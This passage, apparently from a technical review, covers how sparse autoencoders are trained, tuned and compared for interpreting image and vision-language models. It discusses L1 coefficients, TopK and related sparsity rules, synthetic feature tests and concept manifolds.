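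Lim and colleagues also applied the SAE trained on ordinary CLIP to a version adapted with MaPLe, which fits CLIP to a new task by adding learned tokens to its input while leaving its weights frozen. The SAE gave consistent results on the adapted version in tests on 11 datasets. For most datasets, the latents most active for a class were largely the same before and after adaptation. The main exception was EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, where an average of 6.9 latents per class stayed highly active and 4.1 became highly active only after adaptation. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to new labels. However, an SAE trained before adaptation could miss a direction that only adaptation introduces, so this test is somewhat biased toward that conclusion.

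Joseph and colleagues offer the only direct comparison between a general dictionary and one trained on the target data. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs on which CLIP's predictions of gender depend partly on whether the person is blond. They looked for latents that are more active on blond people and set them to zero. If this removes the unwanted cue, accuracy should rise for the group on which CLIP does worst. They did the same for Waterbirds, where the background, land or water, gives a misleading hint about the type of bird.

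| Accuracy on the worst group, in % | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without changes | 77.8 | 22.4 |
| L1 SAE trained on ImageNet | 86.7 | 36.6 |
| TopK SAE trained on ImageNet | 85.0 | 30.8 |
| TopK SAE trained on the dataset itself | 86.1 | 30.2 |

Each figure is the best result over all layers and, for the TopK SAEs on CelebA, over two values of k. The selection rule allowed other groups to lose up to four points. Training on the dataset itself gave no clear advantage. The CelebA figures differ by multiples of 0.56 points, which suggests that the worst group has 180 pictures, so the gap between 86.1% and 86.7% corresponds to one picture. Setting random latents to zero had almost no effect.

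The ImageNet dictionary already contained suitable latents for these tasks. But hair colour, land and water are common in ImageNet, and the result might differ for X-rays or satellite images. The dataset-specific SAEs were all TopK, so the comparison doesn't show how λ would have to change for CelebA or Waterbirds.

Olson and colleagues measured reconstruction error on five further datasets, ranging from ones closely related to ImageNet to textures. Across these datasets, the error fell as more latents were active, and the trend was similar for all SAE types and expansion factors. ResNet's embeddings were especially easy to reconstruct, which Olson and colleagues attribute to features that are highly specific to ImageNet. However, their error measure is not normalized by the variance of the activations, so it will also be low for any network whose embeddings have small values.

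### Published values of λ

The studies' values of λ span nine orders of magnitude, from 10⁻⁷ in Gorton's work to 100 in the sweep by Olson and colleagues. Much of this variation is unrelated to sparsity.

| Study | Activations | λ | Loss | Normalisation | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton | InceptionV1, early layers | 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Penalty weighted by atom length | Not reported | Not reported |
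| Chiaburu and colleagues | DINOv2, ViT, SigLIP; patches | 10⁻⁵ | Both terms summed in the formula | Batch normalisation in the encoder | About 6,100 |
| Fry | CLIP ViT-L/14, class token | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | Error probably averaged | Not reported | 26 |
| Lim and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16, all tokens | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | Error probably averaged | Not reported | 149 to 299 |
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32, MLP outputs | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Mean squared error | Not reported | 57 to 1,978 |
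| Sharma | ConvNeXt-Tiny, final stage | 0.01 | Both terms averaged | Not reported | Not reported |
| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2, CLIP, ResNet; class embeddings | 0.1 to 100 | Both terms summed | Not reported | Varies with λ |
| Anthropic | Small language models | 5 | Both terms summed | Average length √n | 33 to 70 |

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a paper sums or averages the squared error over a vector's entries. Lim and colleagues print a sum, but their numbers fit an average. Fry's SAE has an error of 0.0027 and an R² of 0.86, which implies a total variance of about 0.019. If that were the sum over all 1,024 entries, the vectors would typically lie only about 0.14 from their mean, yet the SAE's active latents add up to about 14. If it is an average, the typical distance is about 4.4, which fits. For a summed error, λ = 8 × 10⁻⁵ becomes about 0.08 for ViT-L/14 and 0.06 for ViT-B/16,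 whose vectors have fewer entries. This nearly removes the apparent gap between these λ values and the lowest that Olson and colleagues tried, 0.1.

After conversion, λ still depends on the size of the activations, the number of concepts per vector and the training recipe. A reader can't correct for any of these from λ alone, so a published λ is useful mainly as a starting point for someone using the same network, layer, tokens and code.

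### Retuning λ for a new setting

The first step is to normalise the new activations with a constant computed separately for each layer and network. This removes differences in activation scale, which are the most easily avoided reason for a reused λ to fail.

The next step is to choose a target for L0. It should be far below the number of entries in a vector, because a code with more active latents than entries doesn't simplify anything. For a vision transformer, patches and class tokens need separate targets and perhaps separate SAEs, because they respond so differently to λ in CLIP. There is no formula for the right number, and a target from another layer is only a first guess, since an L0 of roughly 600 gave an R² of 0.99 at one layer of CLIP and 0.82 at another.

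The researcher then does short training runs over a grid of λ values, each about three times the previous one, spanning at least four orders of magnitude. The grid should also include λ = 0 and a value large enough to switch off nearly all latents. If L0 hardly changes between these extremes, something other than the penalty is determining it, as batch normalisation may have done in the bird experiments. One more run with the old λ shows how well it transfers.

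Two runs, one with an L0 above the target and one below, are enough to estimate λ. At layer 0 of CLIP ViT-B/32, Joseph and colleagues got an L0 of 85 with λ = 8 × 10⁻⁵ and 160 with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵. Interpolating between these points with both λ and L0 on log scales gives a λ of about 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ for an L0 of 100. A full-length run is needed to confirm the estimate, because L0 can keep changing during training.

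The final SAE then needs to be checked on images it did not see in training. One check is R², computed separately for different kinds of image if the dataset is mixed. Another is the number of latents that are dead or very rarely active. If many are dead, a smaller dictionary or a method for reviving latents may help more than a lower λ. Ghost gradients, one such method, also change L0, so λ needs to be adjusted again after adding them.

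The third check replaces the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, without adding the error back, and measures the classifier's accuracy. Related measures can be misleading. With PatchSAE, CLIP's loss for matching images with captions improved slightly, from 1.96 to 1.89, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.3% to 64.8%. Another common measure compares the rise in loss with the rise caused by setting all activations to zero. On this measure, two SAEs from Joseph and colleagues preserved 90% and 91% of CLIP's performance at layers 0 and 1, although the loss rose by 0.09 at layer 0 and by 1.1 at layer 1. The scores were similar because zeroing layer 1 raises the loss much more than zeroing layer 0.

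If accuracy drops too far, the researcher can lower λ and accept a higher L0, or enlarge the dictionary and repeat the sweep. The acceptable drop depends on the purpose. An SAE that lowers accuracy by three points may be good enough for finding a hockey latent, but not for explaining why the classifier confuses two similar breeds of dog.

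## Comparisons with other sparsity rules

An L1 penalty requires a new search for λ on each new layer or dataset, and even a good λ lowers the values of the active latents. Since 2024, researchers have tried several other ways to make the code sparse while keeping the linear decoder and the one-step encoder. The next section covers matching pursuit, which replaces the encoder, and archetypal SAEs, which restrict the atoms.

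### Five alternatives

Let p = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc be the encoder's output before the ReLU. An L1 SAE sets z = ReLU(p) and relies on the penalty to push most entries of p below zero.

A Gated SAE targets shrinkage by separating the choice of active latents from their values. For each latent it computes a gate gᵢ and a non-negative magnitude mᵢ from the activation vector:

zᵢ = mᵢ if gᵢ > 0, otherwise 0

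In a Gated SAE, the L1 penalty applies only to the gates, so it can switch latents off without lowering the values that active latents send to the decoder. Gradients can't pass through the on-off step, so the loss includes a second reconstruction term, computed from the positive gate values alone, to train the gates. The researcher still has to choose λ. Gao and colleagues tried five values between 0.001 and 0.02 for Gated SAEs on GPT-2.

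JumpReLU also targets shrinkage, with a learned threshold θᵢ for each latent:

zᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

JumpReLU is the soft threshold with the subtracted amount added back to every latent that passes. A tiny change in a latent's threshold θᵢ usually leaves the output unchanged, so the true gradient with respect to θᵢ is almost always zero and training needs an approximate one. Training also needs a sparsity penalty, usually on L0, because otherwise nothing would stop the thresholds from falling. The researcher chooses the penalty's coefficient, which for L0 has to grow with the square of the activations' size, by the scaling rule given earlier.

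A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of p and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(p), with loss ‖x − x̂‖²

With TopK, the researcher chooses k, which is also the L0. Gao and colleagues point out that TopK without the encoder bias is a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly k latents pass. The atoms don't need a fixed length, because TopK has no penalty that training could reduce by rescaling them. Gao and colleagues fixed the length anyway because it slightly lowered the error.

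TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input, so a photograph of a blank wall has as many active latents as one of a crowded street. BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest values across a batch of B inputs, so the number of active latents per input (L0) averages k but can vary.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, target splitting and absorption. They arrange the latents in a fixed order and require several nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own:

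loss = Σ ‖x − (W_dec z₁:ₘ + b_dec)‖², summed over a few chosen sizes m

Here z₁:ₘ keeps the first m latents and sets the others to zero. Only the reconstruction error changes, so a Matryoshka SAE can use any of the sparsity rules above. It adds one setting, the list of dictionary sizes. With 4,096 latents, the proportions in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* give nested dictionaries of 256, 768, 1,792 and 4,096 latents.

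The dalmatian example shows why nesting discourages absorption. Suppose the "dog" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "dalmatian" latent is not, and the two features are perpendicular with strength 1. If the dog latent is active on a dalmatian, the smallest dictionary's reconstruction lacks only the dalmatian part, for a squared error of 1. If absorption has switched the dog latent off, the reconstruction lacks both parts, for an error of 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every dalmatian picture, but reduces an L1 penalty by only 0.59λ if the atoms have unit length. If both latents are first included at the same dictionary size, nesting does not discourage absorption in this way.

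### One input under three rules

Suppose an activation vector contains three concepts with perpendicular atoms, at strengths 4, 1 and 0.4, and the encoder reads these strengths correctly.

| Rule | Strength 4 | Strength 1 | Strength 0.4 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.66 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.16 |

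With the first three settings, the same two latents are active, so L0 is 2. The L1 SAE has four times the error of the other two only because of shrinkage. A chart of error against L0 would make JumpReLU and TopK look much better, although all three SAEs use the same atoms and detect the same concepts.

JumpReLU and TopK behave differently when the number of concepts varies between inputs. For a second input with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1.5, JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 keeps all four, while TopK with k = 2 drops the two weakest, giving an error of 6.25. If both inputs form one batch, BatchTopK with an average of two per input keeps the four largest values in the batch, which are 4 from the first input and 4, 3 and 2 from the second. The total error falls from 6.41 with TopK to 3.41, but the first input loses its concept of strength 1 because the second input has stronger ones.

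### The auxiliary loss against dead latents

A latent that never ranks among the k largest gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so TopK can produce dead latents too. Up to 90% of the latents died when Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures. Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents on whatever the active ones failed to reconstruct. It starts from the error e = x − x̂, takes the 512 dead latents with the largest encoder outputs, and decodes them into an estimate ê. The full loss is

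‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖², with α = 1/32

This requires about 10% more computation. Gao and colleagues also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. With both measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. With one vector per image, ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million vectors, so reaching that cutoff would take almost eight passes. The auxiliary loss uses only dead latents and would have no effect before then, so a short training run needs a lower cutoff.

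The L1 SAEs in the same study had about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer. On GPT-2, Gao and colleagues reset the dead latents four times during training. So dead latents alone are a weak reason to abandon L1, although Bozoukov gave that reason for choosing TopK on InceptionV1.

### Language-model comparisons from 2024

Gao and colleagues compared the rules on a late layer of GPT-2 small, using 32,768 latents and several penalties and learning rates for each of the older methods. At equal L0, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than L1 and about the same error as Gated SAEs. Its advantage over L1 grew with dictionary size. TopK also did better than JumpReLU, but that comparison covers a narrow range because the JumpReLU SAEs trained with the usual approximate gradient all had an L0 below 25, even with weak penalties.

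Shrinkage explains only part of TopK's lead. In the refitting test described earlier, the L1 SAEs improved but still did worse than the TopK SAEs. The rest of the difference must come from which latents are active or from the atoms.

Two of their tests measured features more directly. In the first, they took 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment, and found the single latent that best predicted each answer. TopK generally did better than L1. In the second, they automatically described each latent as a set of short text patterns. At similar L0, these patterns covered over 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's activations for TopK as for L1, with only slightly more false alarms. TopK latents therefore seem to have fewer stray activations, which fits a rule that sets small values to zero. The text-pattern method has no direct equivalent for images.

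In June 2024, Anthropic repeated the comparison and found that both TopK and Gated SAEs reconstructed much better than L1 at the same L0. The researchers then scored 100 features by hand, without knowing which SAE each came from, and saw no difference in interpretability. They left out the weakest activations because the patterns there would have revealed the method, so the test did not cover the range where TopK should help most. Anthropic also asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

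The distribution of activity across latents changed with the sparsity rule. At an L0 of about 38, the L1 SAE had 360 latents active on more than one token in a thousand, while the Gated SAE had 4,998. With k = 100, a TopK SAE had dozens of latents that were active on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. Anthropic concluded that researchers should use the better reconstruction to aim for a lower L0.

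Reconstruction quality doesn't establish which features are better. Gao and colleagues imagine an extreme case, a TopK SAE with k = 1 and unlimited latents. It could have an atom for every possible input and reconstruct each one perfectly from a single active latent, yet reveal no structure.

### Vision-language models

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested five dictionary methods on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They used 600,000 normalised embeddings of images and captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK gave the best R² at each L0 on all four models, with BatchTopK slightly ahead. TopK and BatchTopK also trained more stably and needed less tuning. Papadimitriou and colleagues mention four SAE variants in the text but list three in the chart caption,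 so it is unclear whether they also tested an L1 SAE.

When five BatchTopK SAEs were trained on SigLIP2 from different random starting points and the atoms of each pair of SAEs were matched, the average similarity was only 0.16. But 512 of the 4,096 latents accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and their similarity across runs was 0.92. A researcher who finds a striking but rarely active latent should therefore check that it reappears in a second run.

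*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* compares BatchTopK SAEs with and without the Matryoshka loss on CLIP vectors from ImageNet, all with an average of 20 active latents. At an expansion factor of 1, the highest monosemanticity score of any latent was 0.57 to 0.73 without the Matryoshka loss, depending on the layer, and 0.82 to 0.86 with it. The Matryoshka loss also made reconstruction worse, lowering R² by two or three percentage points.

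At an expansion factor of 64, the highest score was 1.00 for both types of SAE. The highest score is a poor guide to a typical latent, because it tends to rise with the number of latents and because a latent active on just two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1. Across all latents, however, scores improved only up to an expansion factor of 4 and then fell, eventually below those at a factor of 1. The paper's main comparison includes no L1 SAE.

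The best original CLIP neuron scored only 0.01, partly because of how the score works. The score rescales activations into weights, and if a neuron has both positive and negative values, most images get a middling weight. The neuron's score is then close to the average similarity of all image pairs, whatever its strongest images have in common. A sparse latent avoids this problem because most images get a weight of zero.

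For the user study described earlier, the conference version of the paper reports slightly higher overall agreement with the score, at 82.8%, but this figure is calculated as if differences in score were spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. Two reasonable SAEs will often differ by less than 0.1, and a person comparing one latent from each would then barely do better than chance at picking the one with the higher score.

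The same paper tests whether the latents can change what a multimodal language model writes. For each of 100 latents from a Matryoshka SAE, the researchers raised the latent's value and asked the model for texts unrelated to its concept, such as a maths problem. In 42.4% of cases, the text followed the request and included the concept, compared with 35.8% for a common steering method that uses the difference between average activations. However, raising a latent for golden retrievers could produce any dog-related text. The researchers suggest that the language model may distinguish concepts too coarsely, so it isn't clear whether the latent or the model failed to separate the breeds.

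### Adding penalties to TopK

TopK does not constrain the latents it discards, so a latent can have a fairly high encoder output on thousands of unrelated pictures as long as k others are higher on each one. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) tested two penalties on the encoder's outputs after the ReLU and before the TopK selection.

The off-support penalty is the sum of the outputs that TopK discards. For strengths of 4, 1 and 0.4 with k = 2, it equals 0.4. It does not penalise the selected latents, so it should not cause the shrinkage usually seen with an L1 penalty. The ratio penalty divides the sum of all outputs by the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 5.4/4.14, or 1.30. The square of this ratio, 1.7, is a rough count of the latents that matter. Three equal strengths would give a count of 3. Multiplying every strength by the same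 number leaves the ratio unchanged, so this penalty favours concentrating the code in fewer latents but does not favour lower strengths overall.

Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects at least once in the batch. The other latents get no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so a penalty would push them down unopposed. In one CLIP setting, removing this restriction raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

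Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs on whole-image vectors from three networks and two datasets, ImageNet and the more varied Open Images, with three random seeds per setting. The table gives the average monosemanticity score at k = 32.

| Network | Dataset | TopK alone | With off-support penalty | With ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ImageNet | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| CLIP | Open Images | 0.416 | 0.445 | 0.425 |
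| SigLIP2 | ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| SigLIP2 | Open Images | 0.536 | 0.546 | 0.538 |
| ViT | ImageNet | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| ViT | Open Images | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.265 |

The off-support penalty changed R² by at most 0.004 in these six settings, so the scores rose without better reconstruction. In Anthropic's result, by contrast, reconstruction improved but people saw no difference in the features. The gains in score were large for the ViT, a transformer trained with image labels, and small for SigLIP2. Each score uses the network under study to measure image similarity, so the rows for different networks aren't comparable.

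To check the scores against labels, Jacquier and colleagues measured class purity, the share of a latent's active images that belong to its most common ImageNet class. At k = 32, the off-support penalty raised purity from 0.244 to 0.384 for the ViT and from 0.220 to 0.278 for CLIP. However, purity depends on how often a latent is active. With k = 32 and 8,192 latents, the average latent is active on 195 of the 50,000 validation images. Each class has only 50 images, so a latent active that often can't have a purity above 0.26. A penalty could therefore raise the average purity by making a few latents very active and the rest rarer. Comparing latents of equal frequency would rule out this explanation.

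Another experiment applied an L1 penalty to the selected latents as well as the discarded ones. As λ rose, R² fell much faster than with the off-support penalty, and the highest monosemanticity score was lower. This suggests that most of the damage from L1 comes from penalizing the latents used for reconstruction.

The penalties also reintroduce a λ that has to be tuned. Jacquier and colleagues chose it separately for every network, dataset and k, with values from 0.00008 to 0.001 for the off-support penalty and from 0.0002 to 0.02 for the ratio penalty. Because the squared error depends on the scale of the activations and the ratio doesn't, the λ for the ratio has to grow by c² to keep the same balance when activations grow by a factor of c. In the one setting for which they describe a full sweep, the scores improved over a wide range of λ, so a reused value might still help, though they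 did not test this.

### Whether k carries over to new data

TopK removes part of the problem of transferring a sparsity setting between layers. Setting k to 32 gives an L0 of 32 on any layer, whereas the same λ gave CLIP SAEs between 57 and 417 active latents depending on the layer. k also doesn't need to be adjusted for the scale of the activations, because doubling all the activations and biases leaves the same latents with the largest outputs.

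However, k has to suit the number of concepts in the input. The two artificial datasets described earlier have vectors of the same length, but each vector contains one concept of strength 4 in the first dataset and sixteen of strength 1 in the second. With k = 4, an SAE with the correct atoms drops twelve of the sixteen concepts in the second dataset and loses 75% of the squared length. In the first dataset, it needs only one of the four latents. Gao and colleagues found that the k largest outputs are almost always positive in practice, so the other three latents would usually be active too, adding weak activations that have little to do with the picture.

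The best test of this on images comes from Jacquier and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs without a penalty. The table gives R² on test images from the dataset used for training.

| Network | ImageNet, k = 32 | ImageNet, k = 64 | ImageNet, k = 128 | Open Images, k = 32 | Open Images, k = 64 | Open Images, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.775 | 0.824 | 0.873 | 0.700 | 0.758 | 0.810 |
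| SigLIP2 | 0.774 | 0.827 | 0.871 | 0.685 | 0.752 | 0.803 |
| ViT | 0.776 | 0.808 | 0.839 | 0.659 | 0.704 | 0.742 |

On ImageNet, k = 32 gave almost exactly the same R² for all three networks. On Open Images, R² was 0.06 to 0.12 lower at every k. By interpolation between the columns, CLIP and SigLIP2 would need a k of roughly 80 to 86 on Open Images to match their R² at k = 32 on ImageNet. The ViT's R² on Open Images was still below that level at k = 128. Reusing a k tuned on ImageNet for Open Images would therefore give the intended L0 but a clearly worse reconstruction.

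The gap may arise because Open Images photographs contain more concepts, or because the Open Images SAEs were trained on fewer pictures (507,444, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million). Jacquier and colleagues' tests of dictionary transfer help separate these explanations. At k = 64, a CLIP SAE trained on ImageNet had an R² of 0.759 on Open Images, almost the same as the 0.758 of the SAE trained on Open Images. For SigLIP2 and the ViT, the ImageNet SAE's R² was lower by only 0.01 and 0.02. Training on more pictures, though from another dataset, therefore didn't remove the gap, which makes it more likely that 64 latents are too few for many Open Images photographs.

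Transfer from Open Images to ImageNet was much worse than the reverse. At k = 64, the CLIP SAE trained on Open Images reached 0.735 on ImageNet, compared with 0.824 for the SAE trained on ImageNet. The smaller training set could be responsible, or Open Images may have too few examples of the fine distinctions, such as dog breeds, that are common in ImageNet. The off-support penalty still helped after transfer, raising the monosemanticity score from 0.427 to 0.460 at k = 64 for CLIP SAEs trained on ImageNet and tested on Open Images.

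These results give no formula for the best k, because R² rises with k while the monosemanticity score falls. In the Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer, raising k from 1 to 50 increased R² from 31% to 75% but made the latents less monosemantic overall. The length of the activation vector also limits k. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with k = 512 on GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, learned many latents that were active most of the time. A k that works on a wide layer could therefore be too large for a narrow one.

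Changing k after training does not make up for a poor initial choice. In Jacquier and colleagues' CLIP tests, keeping more latents than during training raised the error of an ordinary TopK SAE, because it had adapted to the exact k used in training. Both penalties prevented this rise, but only the ratio penalty helped when fewer latents were kept.

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between pictures, but the average number still has to suit the whole dataset. Vector length also matters again, because BatchTopK ranks latent outputs across inputs. In a batch of unnormalised InceptionV1 vectors, most of the active latents would be at positions with large activations, and few would be in the background. After training, implementations usually replace the ranking with a fixed threshold so that a picture's code no longer depends on its batch. The average L0 can then change on a new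 dataset, much as it would for a JumpReLU SAE.

### Sparsity in the image model's own training

All the methods above describe an already trained network. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) instead trained CLIP itself to produce a sparse code. They widened the output of its final layer from 768 numbers to 55,296 and added a ReLU. The network learns from CLIP's usual task of matching pictures with captions, without a decoder or reconstruction error.

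Qin and colleagues first tried other sparsity rules on a small model trained on 15 million picture-caption pairs. An L1 penalty and TopK with k = 512 both made the code very sparse from the start and gave lower accuracy than the ReLU alone, which let sparsity develop gradually. CLIP multiplies the similarity between a picture and a caption by a learned factor, and the sparsity of the final code depends on the cap on this factor. A lower cap gives fewer active entries, though Qin and colleagues have no full theory of why. A cap of 20 reduced accuracy substantially, so the cap needs tuning too.

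They then trained full-size models on 2.2 billion pairs.

| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse, cap of 50 | Sparse, cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of entries active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average accuracy on six ImageNet-type tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Correct picture ranked first for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |

Performance dropped on retrieval but hardly at all on classification. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models mostly represent the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. If so, the problem resembles that of a small k, where a code with few active entries leaves out part of a busy scene.

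The sparse entries also looked more coherent than SAE latents. On ImageNet, the average similarity between pictures that activate the same entry was 0.559 for the sparser model and 0.519 for an SAE from the Prisma toolkit, compared with 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. But the SAE was trained on a smaller CLIP model, using only ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with sparsity. Most entries of Sparse CLIP responded to both pictures and text, whereas almost all the latents Papadimitriou and colleagues found in ordinary vision-language models responded to only one.

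The wider output layer adds 14% to the parameters of the image network, and Qin and colleagues do not settle whether the accuracy gains come from the extra parameters or the sparsity. Their method also requires training the whole network from scratch, so the concepts it finds belong to the new network. Understanding a classifier already in use requires a method that works on its existing activations.

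## Theory and synthetic tests of the linear dictionary

Nobody has a list of the concepts an image classifier uses, so researchers can check an SAE's atoms against the true concepts only when the activations are artificial. They choose the concepts for those activations before training the SAE.

### A test with known features

In 2022, before SAEs became popular on language models, a group of researchers drew 512 random directions in a space with 256 dimensions. They built each artificial activation vector by adding up about five of these directions, each at a strength between 0 and 1. They then trained an L1 SAE with 512 latents on the vectors alone and compared its atoms dⱼ with the true directions f_g. For each true direction they found the most similar atom, and they averaged these similarities:

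MMCS = (1/512) Σ_g max_j cos(f_g, dⱼ)

The score, called mean max cosine similarity, is 1 if every true direction has an exact match. Duplicate atoms and atoms that match no true direction do not lower it.

The SAE recovered the directions almost completely when the penalty coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Both loss terms were averages, so this range is equivalent to a λ of 0.015 to 0.15 for a loss that uses sums. By the soft-threshold formula, a penalty in this range removes only strengths below a threshold that lies between 0.0075 and 0.075. With weaker penalties, the reconstruction error could be low even when the atoms were wrong.

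Dictionaries up to eight times too large still contained most of the true directions, but they needed a larger L1 coefficient. This is probably at least partly because the loss averages the penalty over the latents, which weakens the penalty as the dictionary grows.

With real activations, the true features are unknown, so the researchers looked for indirect signs that the dictionary size and penalty were well chosen. In the toy data, dead latents appeared once the dictionary or the penalty was too large, and the largest dictionary and penalty that produced no dead latents fell inside the good range. This sign did not help on a small language model, where no latents died even in a dictionary of 102,400. SAEs of different sizes trained on that model also learned quite different atoms, with a similarity that never exceeded about 0.4. The researchers suspected noise, too little data or dictionaries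 that were still too small. The language model's features may also be unlike the toy ones, which were separate, nearly perpendicular directions that added together.

### Continuous families

Suppose a layer represents the orientation of a curve as a point on a circle of radius 1. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three atoms to reach every point on the circle. With n evenly spaced atoms, any point is an exact sum of its two nearest atoms, and the average L1 norm of that sum is

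tan(π/n) / (π/n)

The table also gives the average squared error when only the nearest atom can be active, as in a TopK SAE with k = 1.

| Atoms | Average L1 norm, exact reconstruction | Average squared error, one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 1.003 | 0.003 |

Three atoms are enough to describe the circle completely. Adding more still lowers the L1 penalty, and also lowers the error when only one latent is active, so a larger dictionary divides the same circle into smaller pieces. The gain shrinks quickly. Going from 8 atoms to 16 lowers the penalty by only about 0.04λ per vector, and at some point the SAE does better by using its atoms for other concepts. The curve detectors that Gorton found in InceptionV1 may be pieces of such a circle.

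Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call such a family a concept manifold. In their terms, an SAE captures the manifold if a small, fixed group of atoms can reconstruct every point on it, and tiles the manifold if different atoms cover different stretches. Dilution is a messy form of tiling in which many redundant atoms are active at each point and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

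Their theorem assumes that the manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace spanned by k of the atoms. If the reconstruction error is low and the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), an ideal sparse solver using this dictionary will capture the manifold. The coherence limit is 1/3 for two dimensions and 1/5 for three. These limits are strict, since even 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.21.

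The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a dictionary. Neighbouring atoms in the eight-atom tiling have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so the coherence condition excludes tilings. Two atoms are enough for a circle centred on zero only if their coefficients can be negative.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on artificial mixtures of 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and flat discs, in 128 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents. Capture was best at around k = 4. At smaller k, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and at larger k, dilution occurred. These SAEs had no L1 penalty, so replacing the penalty doesn't by itself solve the problem.

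Bhalla and colleagues also trained five types of SAE, including the L1 version, on activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupied. On the manifold for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so recurred every ten years, while others responded to the decade. They did not run this test on an image model, so it remains unknown how common dilution is in a classifier.

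A tiling can still be a useful description. If the SAE reconstructs the circle well, its latents must preserve position on the circle, and an analyst can read the orientation from the two active neighbouring latents. Bhalla and colleagues compare the tiling to groups of brain neurons in which each neuron responds to part of a range. A set of overlapping detectors for curves at different angles is quite easy to understand, arguably easier than two abstract coordinates.

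Tiling causes trouble when an analyst edits a single latent. Suppose eight atoms tile the circle and the activation vector lies on the 45-degree atom. Raising the 0-degree latent by 1 gives a vector at 22.5 degrees with a length of 1.85, far outside the circle. To move along the circle, the analyst has to lower the 45-degree latent at the same time.

Someone who wants to treat the atoms as a group must first find out which ones belong together. The similarity between atoms is a poor guide, because two atoms on the same circle can be perpendicular or even opposite. Bhalla and colleagues instead use an Ising model, borrowed from physics. Each latent i is recorded as sᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if not, and the model fits

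p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ), with the first sum over pairs i < j

The terms hᵢ account for how often each latent is active, so the couplings Jᵢⱼ show which pairs are active together more or less often than expected. Atoms that capture a manifold together have positive couplings, and atoms that tile it have negative ones, because they exclude one another. A strong coupling of either sign therefore suggests that two atoms belong to the same group. On Llama, the method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround, because latents that mix several concepts make the groups less distinct.

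### Nested concepts and matching pursuit

Researchers usually want a dictionary's atoms to be nearly perpendicular, so that one concept isn't mistaken for another. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that this is the wrong target for nested concepts. They propose conditional orthogonality, in which atoms at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular but atoms at the same level may overlap. For example, the atom for what makes a dog a dalmatian would be perpendicular to the atom for "dog", while the atoms for two similar breeds could point in similar directions.

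Overlapping atoms cause interference in a one-step encoder, so Costa and colleagues replace it with matching pursuit, an algorithm from the 1990s with these steps:

1. Start with the whole activation vector, minus the decoder bias, as the residual.
2. Compare the residual with every atom and choose the one with the largest inner product.
3. Set that atom's coefficient to the inner product and subtract its contribution from the residual.
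4. Repeat with the new residual for a fixed number of steps.

Step 3 removes interference. In the earlier example, where a latent activates although its concept is absent, matching pursuit picks the strong concept first and subtracts it, so nothing remains to activate that latent. Matching pursuit also has no L1 penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

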